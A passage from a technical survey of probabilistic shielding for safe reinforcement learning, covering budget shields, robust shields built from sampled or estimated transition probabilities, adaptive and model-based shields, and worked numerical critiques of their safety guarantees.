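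Discounting also changes what the budget means. At γ = 0.995, a crash with cost 1 after 200 steps counts as 0.37. A budget of 0.1 would allow a 27% probability of a crash at that point.

The theory of optimal reward covers only deterministic environments, where each action has a single outcome and the budget does not have to be divided. In a random environment, an agent without a model cannot check whether its budgets for the possible next states have the right average. It therefore assigns one budget to each action, and a fixed rule gives each next state its estimated minimum plus the same surplus. In the two-branch model, ignoring the discount, both sides get 0.5. Suppose the fatal action earns 10 on the left and 1 on the right, and the safe action earns nothing. The best safe policy takes the fatal action only on the left and earns 5 on average. Under the fixed rule, the agent can take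 the fatal action only half of the time on each side, which earns 2.75. For random environments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest learning a function that gives more of the budget to the states where risk is most useful.

ProSh was tested on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs of a million steps each. A robot incurs a cost when it moves too fast or enters a forbidden area, and the limit is 10 per episode, or 5 in the two tasks where it has to reach a goal among hazards. The cost stayed below the limit from the start for the two running robots, and after a brief initial phase in the two circling tasks. In the goal tasks, the average cost stayed within the limit, but the spread between training runs extended beyond it. PPO-Saute was safe there but got almost no reward, while CPO got more reward than ProSh but exceeded the limit. These results are better than the bound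 could guarantee, so the evidence for ProSh is mostly experimental.

### The price of a wrong bound for an undetermined cell

With a budget shield, an undetermined cell needs a value for β. If that value is too low, the agent can enter with a budget that no behaviour inside the cell can keep to. Suppose the shield switches to the safest known behaviour as soon as the run enters such a cell, and the true risk is then at most e above the bound. The violation probability of the whole run is at most

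ν + (probability of entering) · e.

With the earlier figures for the sliding cart, this gives 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.55 = 0.375. If the agent instead keeps following the budget rule with slightly wrong transition probabilities, each step can add a new error. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that, in practice, a budget shield computed from plain estimates of the probabilities often missed its safety target when there were few samples.

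A bound of 1 is always sound, since no risk is higher, but it counts entering the cell as a crash. With ν = 0.1, the run may enter such cells with a total probability of at most 0.1. This is still less strict than the cautious default, since a drone could accept a 1% chance that the wind pushes it into an undetermined cell. But if all routes from the initial state pass through these cells, β is also 1 at the start, and no shield exists for any limit below 1.

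When a cell's bound is 1, the agent enters it with a risk budget of 1, so the shield allows any action in the part of the state space where least is known. The guarantee holds because the risk calculation already counted a violation as certain once the agent entered the cell. A designer should still impose the safest known action there, which can prevent real accidents even though it does not improve the proved bound.

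The loss of reward can be large. In the robust-shielding paper, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bound it, for the case where each sequence of cells comes from only one sequence of concrete states, by

2B · g / (g + ν − β(initial state)).

The total reward of a run lies between −B and B, and g is the largest gap between β and the best possible bound in any cell. With ν = 0.1 and an initial bound of 0.02, a gap of 0.01 limits the loss to 0.22B. A gap of 0.95, which a bound of 1 can easily cause, raises that limit to 1.84B, when no policy could lose more than 2B. The formula is pessimistic because one cell with a large gap makes g large, even if the best policy never reaches that cell.

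A modest refinement can recover much of this freedom. For the cart's leftover cell [2.5, 2.625), the proved bound is 0.0625. With ν = 0.1, the agent may enter the cell in every run and still have 0.0375 of its risk budget left for other risks. If the bound were 1, entering the cell in one run out of ten would use the whole budget.

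## Shields built from estimated transition probabilities

A budget shield needs the probability of every transition that matters for safety. Engineers rarely know these probabilities exactly, but they often have a simulator or records of earlier runs. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use samples from such sources to compute a set of possible probabilities that contains the true ones with a chosen confidence. Their shield enforces the run limit ν under the worst-case probabilities in the set. They collect all samples before the agent starts to learn, whereas Brorholt and colleagues update their adaptive shield during learning.

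### From samples to sets of probabilities

A robust MDP has a set of possible distributions for each state and action instead of a single one. The interval MDP is the most common form. To build one, the program tries every action N times in every state, counts the next states, and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for each transition. If each interval misses the true probability with a chance of at most τ, and the model has ψ transitions, then all the intervals contain the true probabilities with a confidence of at least 1 − ψτ. Such sets are usually called "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately" to the width of the intervals.

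Take a model with 10,000 possible transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, so that τ = 0.000005. If an action never led to a crash in 1,000 samples, the upper bound on its crash probability is

1 − (τ/2)^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.013.

More samples lower this bound but never bring it to zero, so sampling alone cannot rule out a transition. One solution is to rely on engineers who already know which transitions exist. Another is to assume that every existing transition has at least some minimum probability p_min. If the lower bounds of the observed transitions add up to more than 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is too small for another transition. For an action that always led to the same next state, this takes 252 samples with p_min = 0.05 and 1,284 with p_min = 0.01. The test would miss a failure rarer than p_min, and shields are often meant to prevent rare failures.

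### The budget rule under the worst case

The bound β on V_min must now hold for every member of the set. It equals 1 in unsafe states, and in all others it satisfies

min over actions a, max over permitted P, of Σ P(s′) · β(s′) ≤ β(s).

The left side is the robust Bellman operator applied to β. The agent chooses an action, and an adversary then chooses the most dangerous distribution that the data allow. The budget rule changes in the same way. If the agent takes action a with probability d(a) and then assigns the budget q_a(s′) to the next state s′, the shield requires

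Σ d(a) · [max over permitted P of Σ P(s′) · q_a(s′)] ≤ q.

A shield exists only if β is at most ν in the initial state.

Uncertainty about transition probabilities tightens the limits on unequal budgets. In the two-branch model with a run limit of 0.5, suppose an engineer samples the chance event 400 times and it goes left 200 times, which gives a 95% interval of [0.45, 0.55]. An agent that wants to take the fatal action only on the left would declare budgets of 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The adversary then sends the run left with probability 0.55, so the average budget is 0.55 and the shield rejects the choice. With a budget of 0 on the right, the highest permitted budget on the left is 0.5 / 0.55 ≈ 0.91, so the agent can take the fatal action there 91% of the time. After 20,000 samples with the same even split, the figure rises to about 99%. Uncertainty doesn't affect two budgets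 of 0.5, because they average 0.5 whatever the true probability is.

Like ProSh, the published implementation sets each next state's budget to that state's bound β plus a surplus that is the same for every next state. The agent therefore cannot choose its budgets freely and reserve the surplus risk for the branch where it gets more reward.

### Soundness and optimality

By the soundness theorem, if the sets contain the true transition probabilities, every policy the shield accepts has a violation probability of at most ν in the real environment. The induction for exact probabilities still works because the true distribution is a member of the set, so the average of the next budgets under that distribution cannot exceed the worst-case average, which is at most q. An agent that follows the rule also always has a permitted choice.

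The optimality theorem limits how much reward the agent loses because of the uncertainty. Its proof starts from the best safe policy for the true environment, which may exceed ν under other members of the set. Suppose no permitted distribution differs from the true one by more than η in the probability of any event, and a run takes at most H steps on average until its outcome is settled. The excess risk is then at most ηH. Suppose also that some cautious policy keeps its risk at or below ν − κ even in the worst case. An agent that follows the cautious policy with probability

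r = ηH / (κ + ηH)

and the best policy otherwise stays within ν for every member of the set. If the total reward of a run lies between −B and B, this mixture costs at most 2Br. A loose bound β adds the loss described for the budget shield.

With η = 0.001, H = 50 and κ = 0.05, r is 0.5, so the theorem permits a loss as large as B. Reducing η to 0.0001 lowers r to 0.09. For a model with 10 states and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, however, the general formula that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give for H yields 10¹¹ steps. The theorem therefore shows that the loss approaches zero as the data grow, but it gives little information about the loss for any particular amount of data.

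The theorem also has conditions that are not required for soundness. Each sequence of cells must come from only one sequence of concrete states, and the cautious policy must exist. For undiscounted rewards, all members of the set must have the same transitions and may differ only in their probabilities. The theorem assumes that the agent can choose its budgets freely, so it does not cover the implementation, which sets them by a fixed rule.

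### Confidence in the data and risk in the runs

The shield guarantees, with confidence c, that the violation probability is at most ν. The confidence accounts for randomness in the samples, which the engineer draws once, while the violation probability accounts for the new random events in each run. The Pacman experiments used c = 0.95 and ν = 0.05.

One can calculate a single number from these two. If the sets miss the true probabilities, the risk could be as high as 1, so the chance that one fresh dataset and one run end in a violation is at most

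0.05 + 0.95 · 0.05 = 0.0975.

In practice, the same dataset is used for many runs. Each of a thousand runs has a risk of a violation of at most 0.05 if the data are good, but misleading data would introduce the same error into all of them and could cause a violation in every run.

Very different shields can also have the same merged number. A shield with a confidence of 0.9999 and a run limit of 0.0974 also gets 0.0975, and it almost certainly keeps the risk below 10%. The Pacman shield probably keeps the risk below 5%, but there is up to a 5% chance that it does not limit the risk at all. An operator who can tolerate occasional accidents but not a fleet-wide failure should prefer the shield with higher confidence.

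In the model with 10,000 transitions, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.99% takes only about 1.5 times as many samples for the same upper bound on the probability of an unobserved crash. Monitoring can also detect misleading data. A hundred violations in a thousand runs would be practically impossible at a risk of 0.05, so they would mean that the sets are wrong or that the environment has changed.

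### Shields from point estimates

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields on six tasks:

| Task | States in the shield's model | Run limit ν |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 1,040 | 0.5 |
| Media streaming with a random danger level | 2,222 | 0.5 |
| Colour bomb | 225 | 0.5 |
| Colour bomb, reaching a medic in time after a bomb | 4,950 | 0.01 |
| Pacman | 4,624 | 0.05 |
| Pacman with slippery moves | 4,624 | 0.5 |

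The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action and an overall confidence of 95%, with results averaged over three training runs. One robust shield was given the set of transitions that exist, and another was given only p_min. For comparison, the experiments also included the earlier budget shield, both with the exact probabilities and with the observed frequencies in their place.

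The shield built from observed frequencies often broke the run limit at small and moderate sample sizes. Its agents often earned high rewards, as in Pacman. The robust shields stayed within the limit wherever the program could build them. In slippery Pacman, small samples left the sets so wide that no robust shield existed, even with a run limit of 0.5. With more samples, the rewards under the robust shields rose nearly to the level reached with exact probabilities. The paper shows violations and rewards only as curves.

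Point estimates fail because a dangerous action can look safe in a small sample. Suppose an action crashes with probability 0.1 and the program samples it ten times. There is a 35% chance that no crash occurs, in which case the shield treats the action as free of risk. If ten states have such an action, the chance that at least one of them looks harmless is 99%. A learning agent will find that state if the action there earns a reward. After ten samples without a crash, the robust shield with the 10,000 transitions from before would set the upper bound on the crash probability at 0.72. This prevents the mistake, but the bound is so high that ten samples are too few to build a useful shield.

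The experiments are weaker evidence for strict limits. In four of the six tasks, the limit permits a violation in half of the episodes. Each evaluation has only 15 episodes, so a single violation gives a rate of 0.067, which is above both of the strict limits. The method also needs a simulator that can start in any state of the shield's model. Pacman has 4,624 such states, so taking 20,000 samples from each requires about 92 million simulated moves per action.

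### When a cell has no single transition probability

The theorems let the shield work on cells only if all states in a cell share the same set of possible transition probabilities between cells. The real system has one distribution per state and action, so when the shield learns an unknown system, these probabilities must be exactly equal throughout the cell. The paper's appendix calls this an exact safety abstraction. In Pacman, an abstraction that leaves out the coins meets the condition.

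This condition rarely holds when there are undetermined cells, since most of those cells exist because their concrete states behave differently. If every cell met the condition, all concrete states in a cell would have the same possible successor cells. The cautious and optimistic computations of the safety game would then agree, and every cell would be winning or losing unless the computation stopped early or used approximations.

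Samples pooled over such a cell estimate an average, like the 0.2 for the sliding cart, and more samples only narrow the interval around it. The soundness theorem holds only if the probability is valid from every position in the cell, and no such probability exists here. With a run limit of 0.25, the shield would let the agent enter the cell in every run, even at position 2.9. If the data come from an earlier policy, the average also depends on where that policy entered the cell, so it can change when the agent behaves differently.

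A designer can avoid the condition by giving all the states in a cell one set of distributions, wide enough to contain the true distribution of each. The soundness theorem requires the states to share only the set, not the same probability. For the cart's leftover cell [2.5, 2.625), the interval [0, 0.0625] for the probability of a fall is wide enough. The run limit then holds wherever the agent enters the cell, although the optimality theorem usually no longer applies.

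### Covering the worst state of a cell

Samples alone cannot provide such a set, because a cell contains infinitely many states and the ones between the samples may behave differently. This requires an extra assumption about how neighbouring states are related. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) assumes known Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast a quantity can change as the state varies. It also assumes that the coordinates of the next state are independent of each other given the current state and action. It uses noisy observations to derive bounds that hold throughout each cell, with a single confidence level for all the bounds holding at once.

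For the cart, the risk of a fall rises by at most 2.5 per unit of distance. Suppose an engineer samples only the midpoint of [2.5, 2.625), where no cart falls. The edges are 0.0625 away, so the risk anywhere in the cell is at most

2.5 · 0.0625 ≈ 0.156,

plus the sampling error. This is sound but two and a half times the true maximum. To keep the extra margin below 0.01, the cells could be at most 0.008 wide, which means 125 of them between 2 and 3. The margin can also add transitions that never occurred in the data, as *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* points out. Their lower bounds are then zero, so some members of the set contain the transition and others do not, which breaks a condition of the optimality theorem for undiscounted rewards.

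*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, by Robert Reed and Morteza Lahijanian, builds a whole shield on such intervals. They assume that the unknown dynamics are smooth to a known degree and that the noise is bounded. They learn the dynamics with a neural network combined with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method with error bounds. The shield removes actions until every policy that uses the remaining ones has a violation probability below 0.05. In cells where no action meets this limit, it keeps the safest one without a guarantee.

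In a simulated spacecraft with 51,450 cells, the shield could guarantee safety over two one-minute steps in 59.6% of the cells. In 20.4%, no action had a guarantee. When Reed and Lahijanian required safety over unlimited time, no action in any cell met the requirement, which they attribute to information missing from the chosen state variables. In 1,000 simulated missions of ten orbits with random actions, the two-step shield kept every satellite working, while every unshielded satellite failed well before the end. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider this type of shield overly conservative because it limits the risk of every combination of permitted actions and does not keep track of a budget. However, it accounts for differences between states in a cell, which the sampling procedure in their own experiments does not.

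### Shielding from a fixed dataset

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) considers an agent that learns only from records of an earlier baseline policy and cannot collect more samples where data are scarce. SPIBB, a standard algorithm for this setting, copies the baseline wherever an action is too rare in the data, so it relies on the baseline being safe. The shield removes dangerous actions from both the baseline and the new policy, so the original baseline no longer has to be safe.

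The program uses Hoeffding's inequality to compute a confidence interval for each transition probability, dividing the permitted error probability among all transitions. It allows an action if the worst-case probability of a violation within these intervals is below the threshold θ, assuming the safest behaviour afterwards. With 90% confidence, every allowed action then also meets this threshold in the true MDP, provided that the engineers know which transitions exist and that at least one action passes the test in every state. This guarantee is weaker than a limit on the violation probability over a whole run, because the shield doesn't account for earlier risks, which can add up, as in the three-state example.

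The intervals are also too narrow to guarantee the stated confidence. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency, but the intervals are centred on an estimate that mixes the data with artificial counts, such as nine for each possible next state in Pacman. They would have to be wider by the difference between this estimate and the observed frequency. The difference is negligible with many samples, but it can be larger with the small datasets the method is designed for.

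A fixed θ also tends to allow more actions as the dataset grows, because the margins shrink. Suppose an action has a one-step risk of 0.15 and θ is 0.2. If 100 samples give a margin of 0.22, the upper bound is 0.37 and the shield blocks the action. If 10,000 samples reduce the margin to 0.02, the upper bound is 0.17 and the shield allows it. Galesloot and colleagues found that the shielded baseline performed worse with larger datasets in some tasks because the shield allowed more risky actions. A designer who chooses θ on a small dataset is partly relying on wide intervals for safety, and should lower θ as the dataset grows.

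The experiments covered four tasks with 26 to about 118,000 states, and each experiment was repeated 1,000 times. The shielded algorithms earned more reward than the unshielded ones with little data and about the same with plenty. In Pacman, the largest task, the average of the ten worst shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies learned from small datasets did not reach the goal but almost never fell in. The paper infers safety from the rewards, arguing that a negative average can only come from unsafe states. But a positive average does not show that the risk is below θ, so the experiments support the gain in reward better than the safety guarantee.

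### Unreliable sensors and long horizons

An agent may misread its current state even when the dynamics are known. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, by William Scarbro and Ravi Mangal, covers this case. A POMDP is an MDP whose state the agent cannot observe directly. Engineers use labelled data to estimate how often each state produces each sensor report, again using Clopper-Pearson intervals. The shield keeps a set of beliefs, which are probability distributions over the possible states, and updates the set after every action and report.

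In an example with two states, the belief in state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A report arrives that state 1 produces with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 and state 2 with one between 0.2 and 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible new belief in state 1 is

0.4 · 0.7 / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it at a threshold of 0.5 and blocks it at 0.6.

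The guarantee again has two layers. With confidence λ over the training data, the agent stays in the safe set for H steps with a probability of at least (βγ)^H. Here β is the belief threshold, not the earlier bound on V_min, and γ is the lowest probability that a safe action keeps the system in the safe set for one step. If βγ is 0.99 and the run has 50 steps, the guaranteed probability is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605,

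so the guarantee permits a violation in almost 40% of runs. A guarantee of 95% over 50 steps would require about 0.999 per step. The confidence λ does not shrink with the horizon, because the training data are either representative or not for the whole run. Multiplying λ by the other number at every step would count the same possible error 50 times.

Measured safety was much better than guaranteed. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, the guaranteed probability that a taxiing aircraft avoids failure for 20 steps is 35.8%, while 66% to 73% of simulated runs had no failure. For a robot moving among obstacles for 25 steps, the guarantee is 27.7%, compared with 92% to 94% in simulation. The guarantees are low because the formula assumes that every action is only just acceptable, which rarely happens throughout a run. A risk budget keeps the guarantee from shrinking with each step by limiting the risk of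 the whole run from the start, but a shield that uses one works only if the agent's state is known.

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shield with one that treats the estimated sensor probabilities as exact. In the table, "stuck" means the shield blocked every action. Each shield uses the threshold at which it had the fewest failures, and each entry comes from 200 runs.

| Task and sensor errors | Point estimates: failed / stuck | Intervals: failed / stuck |
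|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, random within the intervals | 35.5% / 15.5% | 25.5% / 21.5% |
| Aircraft, chosen to cause failures | 37.5% / 14.0% | 27.0% / 34.5% |
| Obstacles, random within the intervals | 16% / 52% | 6% / 80% |
| Obstacles, chosen to cause failures | 12% / 56% | 8% / 78% |

The intervals reduced failures in all four cases, but in the obstacle task only 14% of runs finished safely, compared with 32% for point estimates. Stopping is acceptable for a robot that can wait for help, but much less so for an aircraft on an active runway. The computation was also too slow for the two larger tasks, which had 82 and 344 states.

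Apart from a failure state, the aircraft's 16 states are cells that each combine one of five ranges of distance from the centre line with one of three ranges of heading. The estimated sensor probabilities are therefore averages over the images in each cell. A controller that keeps the aircraft near the edge of a cell may face more misreadings than the intervals allow.

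## Shields that are recomputed or sampled while the agent learns

The robust shields in the previous section need samples from a simulator that can start in any state. Without one, the data must come from the agent's own attempts at the task, which already need a shield. In their 2026 paper on adaptive shielding, Brorholt and colleagues build the shield during training. They assume that engineers know which transitions exist but not how likely they are. A program counts the observed transitions and, by default every 1,000 episodes, recomputes the shield from all the counts.

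### The rule and its estimators

For each action, the program computes the lowest probability of a violation within the next h steps that the agent can still achieve after taking that action. The shield allows every action for which this probability is at most θ. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose probability is within κ of the lowest. The defaults are θ = 0.05, κ = 0.01 and h = 100. Like the earlier threshold rules, this one does not limit the risk of a whole run.

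Brorholt and colleagues compare three ways to estimate the transition probabilities. The MAP estimator (maximum a posteriori) gives a single number, the observed frequency after adding nine artificial counts for each possible next state. Like the offline shield of Galesloot and colleagues, the PAC estimator puts a Hoeffding interval around this number, with a total permitted error of 10%. The LUI estimator (linearly updating intervals), the default, starts from a wide interval and gives it the weight of ten earlier observations. If new data contradict the interval, the weight drops to five, so the interval moves faster.

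Suppose an action either crashes or does not, the starting interval is practically [0, 1], and the model has 1,000 transitions. The estimators then give these results:

| Estimator | Crash probability after 2 crashes in 100 trials | Trials without a crash until the estimate or upper bound is at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.093 | 162 |
| LUI | [0.018, 0.109] | 190 |
| PAC | [0, 0.316] | about 2,300 |

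Only the PAC intervals come with a confidence level for a finite amount of data, and they need over ten times as many trials as the others.

### Robust and optimistic shields

In an example from the paper, an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks the action because the upper bound is over the limit, while an optimistic shield uses the lower bound and allows it.

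A designer faces the same choice with any interval that contains the threshold, but here the choice also affects the data. Once a robust shield blocks the action, the agent stops trying it, so the interval stops narrowing and the action stays blocked even if its true risk is only 10%. An optimistic shield lets the agent keep trying the action, which provides the data to correct the shield but also leads to violations. If the true risk is 30%, the LUI lower bound passes 20% after a little over 20 trials, about six of which end in a violation. The PAC lower bound takes about 420 trials, with about 130 violations.

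Brorholt and colleagues respond by letting the agent ignore the shield with a probability of 5% at each step and pick at random from all actions, including blocked ones. Unblocking an action this way can be slow. In a state with four actions, the agent tries a particular blocked action on 1.25% of its visits. If the action's true risk is 10%, a robust LUI shield allows it only after about 80 trials, or about 6,400 visits to that state.

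The random choices are still worthwhile. When they were restricted to allowed actions in the experiments, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had accepted one route, so it missed better routes in two of the five tasks.

### Results in five tasks

The tasks have between 202 and 2,000 states:

- Aircraft: avoid another plane that changes altitude at random.
- Antlion: walk around a predator, with a risk of slipping towards it.
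- Sinkholes: reach one of several goals without falling into a hole.
- Crossroads: choose between a safe road and a more rewarding, dangerous one.
- Gravity: visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing.

Brorholt and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times. They compared the adaptive shield with an "oracle" shield that uses the true probabilities, and with an unshielded agent penalized for violations. In most tasks, the agent committed about as many violations during training with the adaptive shield as with the oracle. The unshielded agent was generally less safe, most clearly in the crossroads and gravity tasks.

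The next table shows the reward of the final policy and its violation probability per episode, for the robust LUI shield with different intervals between updates:

| Task | Every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 episodes | Every 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94, 12.9% | 14.89, 8.3% | 14.72, 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74, 9.7% | 5.27, 4.5% | 6.06, 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71, 5.4% | 57.05, 3.6% | 57.93, 3.6% |
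| Crossroads | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% |
| Gravity | −2.32, 0.0% | 8.27, 3.9% | 12.92, 8.2% |

With the default settings, the final policy for the aircraft has a risk of 8.3%, although θ is 5%. The other plane's random movements take a lot of data to learn, so the shield mostly relies on the κ rule, which sets no absolute limit. In gravity, the agent with the oracle shield earned a reward of 19.86 at a risk of 4.5%, so not knowing the probabilities reduced the reward by more than half. The unshielded agent earned 30.35 there but crashed in 99.2% of episodes.

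No update interval is best in every environment. Less frequent updates made the final policy safer in aircraft and antlion but riskier in gravity. The κ rule may explain part of this. Before the first update there are no data, so the worst-case risk of almost every action is close to 1. Almost all actions are then within κ of the safest, so the first shield blocks very little, although it is meant to be cautious. A later first update gives the agent more time to explore with few actions blocked. The first update changes the shield so much that the reward drops in antlion, sinkholes and gravity until the agent adapts.

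Neither optimistic nor robust shields were always safer. In the aircraft task, the optimistic shields produced safer policies than the robust ones. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent finds a mediocre route early and visits it often, so the intervals for that route become narrow. A robust shield then steers the agent toward this route instead of a safer one it has hardly tried. A robust shield gave the lowest final risk in antlion (2.8%) and gravity (0.0%), but its reward in gravity was only −2.56. The MAP shield did poorly in antlion, where the agent hardly left the area around its starting point.

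The horizon h had a large effect in two tasks. In crossroads, the agent took the dangerous road at every tested horizon up to 75 steps and failed in 40.1% of episodes. At 100 steps or more, it took the safe road. In gravity, extending the horizon from 6 to 200 steps reduced the risk from 47.1% to 1.5% and the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

### What the adaptive shield guarantees during training

The adaptive shield gives no safety guarantee during training, because the random actions bypass it. An aircraft episode has 20 steps, so 64% of episodes contain at least one random action.

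Even without these actions, the PAC intervals would not justify 90% confidence for a whole training run. That figure applies to one shield computed from one dataset, but a run of 10,000 episodes computes nine shields from growing data. If each has a 10% probability of being wrong, these probabilities could add up to 90%, which leaves a guaranteed confidence of 10% that all nine are right. Hoeffding's inequality also assumes a fixed sample size, whereas the number of times the agent tries an action depends on earlier outcomes. A designer would need intervals that remain valid under repeated checks.

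All three estimators converge to the true probabilities if the agent keeps trying every transition. The shield then approaches the oracle, but there is no theorem on how quickly. The low number of violations during training is therefore only an experimental result. The final risks in the table are exact, but Brorholt and colleagues computed them from the true probabilities, which a user would not have. A user could instead stop training and test the finished policy in many runs, as in the bouncing-ball experiments.

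### Simulating futures in a learned model

A program can also estimate the risk anew before every action, which avoids storing a value for each state. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this for Atari games in which the agent sees only the screen. Their method uses DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that builds a predictive model of its environment from experience. Engineers do not describe how the game works and only label which states are unsafe. Each decision goes as follows:

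1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The program simulates 512 futures of 15 steps in the learned model. Each starts with the proposed action and continues with the agent's current policy.
3. Neural networks trained to predict later violations extend the look-ahead to 30 steps.
4. If the share of futures without a violation is at least 1 − Δ + ε, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations chooses one.

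Here Δ is the permitted risk and ε is a margin for estimation error. With Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.09, at least 507 of the 512 futures must be safe.

The estimate describes the agent's current policy, whereas most of the earlier shields assume the safest possible behaviour after the action. This shield can therefore block an action that would be safe if the agent acted carefully afterwards. Like the θ rule, it does not limit the risk of a whole run.

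To keep the estimation error within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the number of simulated futures m must satisfy

m ≥ (2 / ε²) · ln(2 / δ).

For ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.01, the settings listed in Goodall and Belardinelli's follow-up paper, this gives 1,309 futures. The 512 they used give only about 75% confidence. With a perfect model, 328 would be enough for 99%.

The formula also assumes that the learned model is accurate in every state. For a horizon of n steps, the model's probability for any one-step event must be within ε/n (0.003 for 30 steps) of the true probability. The follow-up paper uses a different measure of model error, and its condition implies a limit of 0.0015. This stricter limit is safer, because under the looser one, one-step errors can add up over the horizon to the whole margin and leave nothing for sampling error.

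Such accuracy takes a lot of data. For a grid world with four actions and four possible next states, the 2023 paper's formula for models learned from counts requires about 14 million trials of each action in each state for an error of 0.003 at 99% confidence. The Atari agents had 10 million steps in total. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption quite strong and suggest that it may only need to hold in the states that matter for safety. They also acknowledge few guarantees early in training, when the model, the backup policy and the networks that predict violations all start untrained.

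The experiments compared DreamerV3 with and without the shield, in one training run per game:

| Game | Violations without → with shield | Best score without → with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 → 12,638 | 14,738 → 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 → 66,248 | 24 → 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 → 132,147 | 2,369 → 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 → 10,936 | 97,000 → 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 → 40,147 | 4,860 → 145,550 |

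The shield reduced violations by 21% to 97%, but thousands remained in every game. In Enduro, an unshielded agent using a different algorithm, Rainbow, had 108,000 violations, fewer than the shielded agent. The scores probably rose because avoiding violations also helps the player in these games, as Goodall and Belardinelli note.

Reward and safety conflict more in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to goals among hazards. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) found that the shielded agent's results varied widely on these tasks. They suspect that the agent keeps steering through a hazard because the direct route earns more reward, while the shield keeps braking, so the robot does not take the safe way round. To address this, they subtract predicted violations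 from the agent's learning signal.

In the simplest of the three tasks, the shielded agent with this penalty had 9,354 violations in a million steps, compared with 24,996 for an unshielded DreamerV3 agent trained with an adjustable penalty. The shielded agent's average return was also lower, at 17.3 compared with 19.2. In the other two tasks, it again had fewer violations and a lower return. In a run of ten million steps, training became unstable with the simple penalty but remained stable with two more elaborate versions.

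### Revising the abstraction from observations

The methods so far learn probabilities or a predictive model. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) also refines the cells while the system runs. Its shield corrects a traffic-light controller. It weighs the difference between the queues in the two directions against a fixed cost for overruling the controller, so it judges actions by cost rather than by violation probability.

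The number of waiting cars has no upper limit, so the abstraction counts only up to a cut-off, initially three cars per road. All longer queues belong to the same cell as a queue of three, so the shield treats queues of four and ten cars alike and does not intervene. Every 500 seconds, the program raises each road's cut-off to the longest queue observed there and computes a new shield. In one simulation, the cut-offs rose from 3 on all four roads to 10, 9, 14 and 4. After traffic had shifted towards one direction, the shields reduced the total waiting time by orders of magnitude. This kind of refinement uses computing time only on states that the system has reached.

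To follow changes in traffic, the program multiplies old transition counts by a factor λ whenever it adds a new observation. The main experiment used λ = 0.3, which soon gives the latest observation about 70% of the weight. A safety shield could not use such a low factor, because five safe outcomes after a crash would reduce the estimated crash probability from 70% to below 0.2%.

A higher factor could be useful for an undetermined cell, because the agent's behaviour inside the cell changes as it learns. Suppose the sliding cart enters its cell 900 times at position 2.3 and never falls, and the agent then switches to 2.9, where it falls on three visits in four. The overall frequency of falls exceeds 10% only after 139 more visits and about 104 falls. With λ = 0.99, the estimate exceeds 10% after 15 visits and about 11 falls, but it reflects only roughly the last 100 visits, too few to show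 that a risk is below about 3%.

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that does not require engineers to know which transitions exist. The algorithm builds a model from records of the agent's behaviour and merges two states if a statistical test finds no difference in what happens after them. With few records, the test can miss a difference, so the algorithm may merge a dangerous state with a harmless one. The first shield blocks nothing, and later shields cannot account for a danger that does not appear in the records. The method can therefore reduce repeated violations but cannot guarantee safety while the agent explores.

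### Safety before the model is accurate

Stronger guarantees during learning require more knowledge at the start. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) assume that engineers provide a backup controller and a safe region that the system never leaves under this controller. Outside the region, the shield allows an action only if the backup controller could then return the system to it within a fixed number of steps without a violation. At each step t, a Gaussian process model, which gives an uncertainty range with each prediction, must support this recovery with a probability of at least 1 − εₜ.

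The risks permitted at each step, εₜ, add up to a limit on the risk for the whole run. For a simulated hopping robot, εₜ = 0.0001 over 1,000 steps guarantees at least a 90% probability of safety. The program calculates the uncertainty directly because sampling would take too long. With εₜ = 0.00001, the sampling formula quoted in the paper requires about 460,000 simulations per decision at 99% confidence, although the paper gives 46,000.

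This guarantee holds only once the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are accurate, and only if the uncertainty is close to a normal distribution. The learning curves show some violations early in training, before the estimates were accurate. Tests at the end of training found no violations in any of the ten tasks. For the hopping robot, the shield overrode the agent at every step, so the robot earned the full reward for staying upright but none for moving forward.

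*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a shield that can be safe from the first step. Engineers write the system's equations of motion with unknown quantities in them and prove the shield safe for all values of those quantities within given bounds. As the agent gathers information, the bounds tighten and the shield allows more actions. The method does not guarantee when useful observations will arrive, so the agent may stay restricted for a long time, but it is safe without those observations as long as the bounds are correct.
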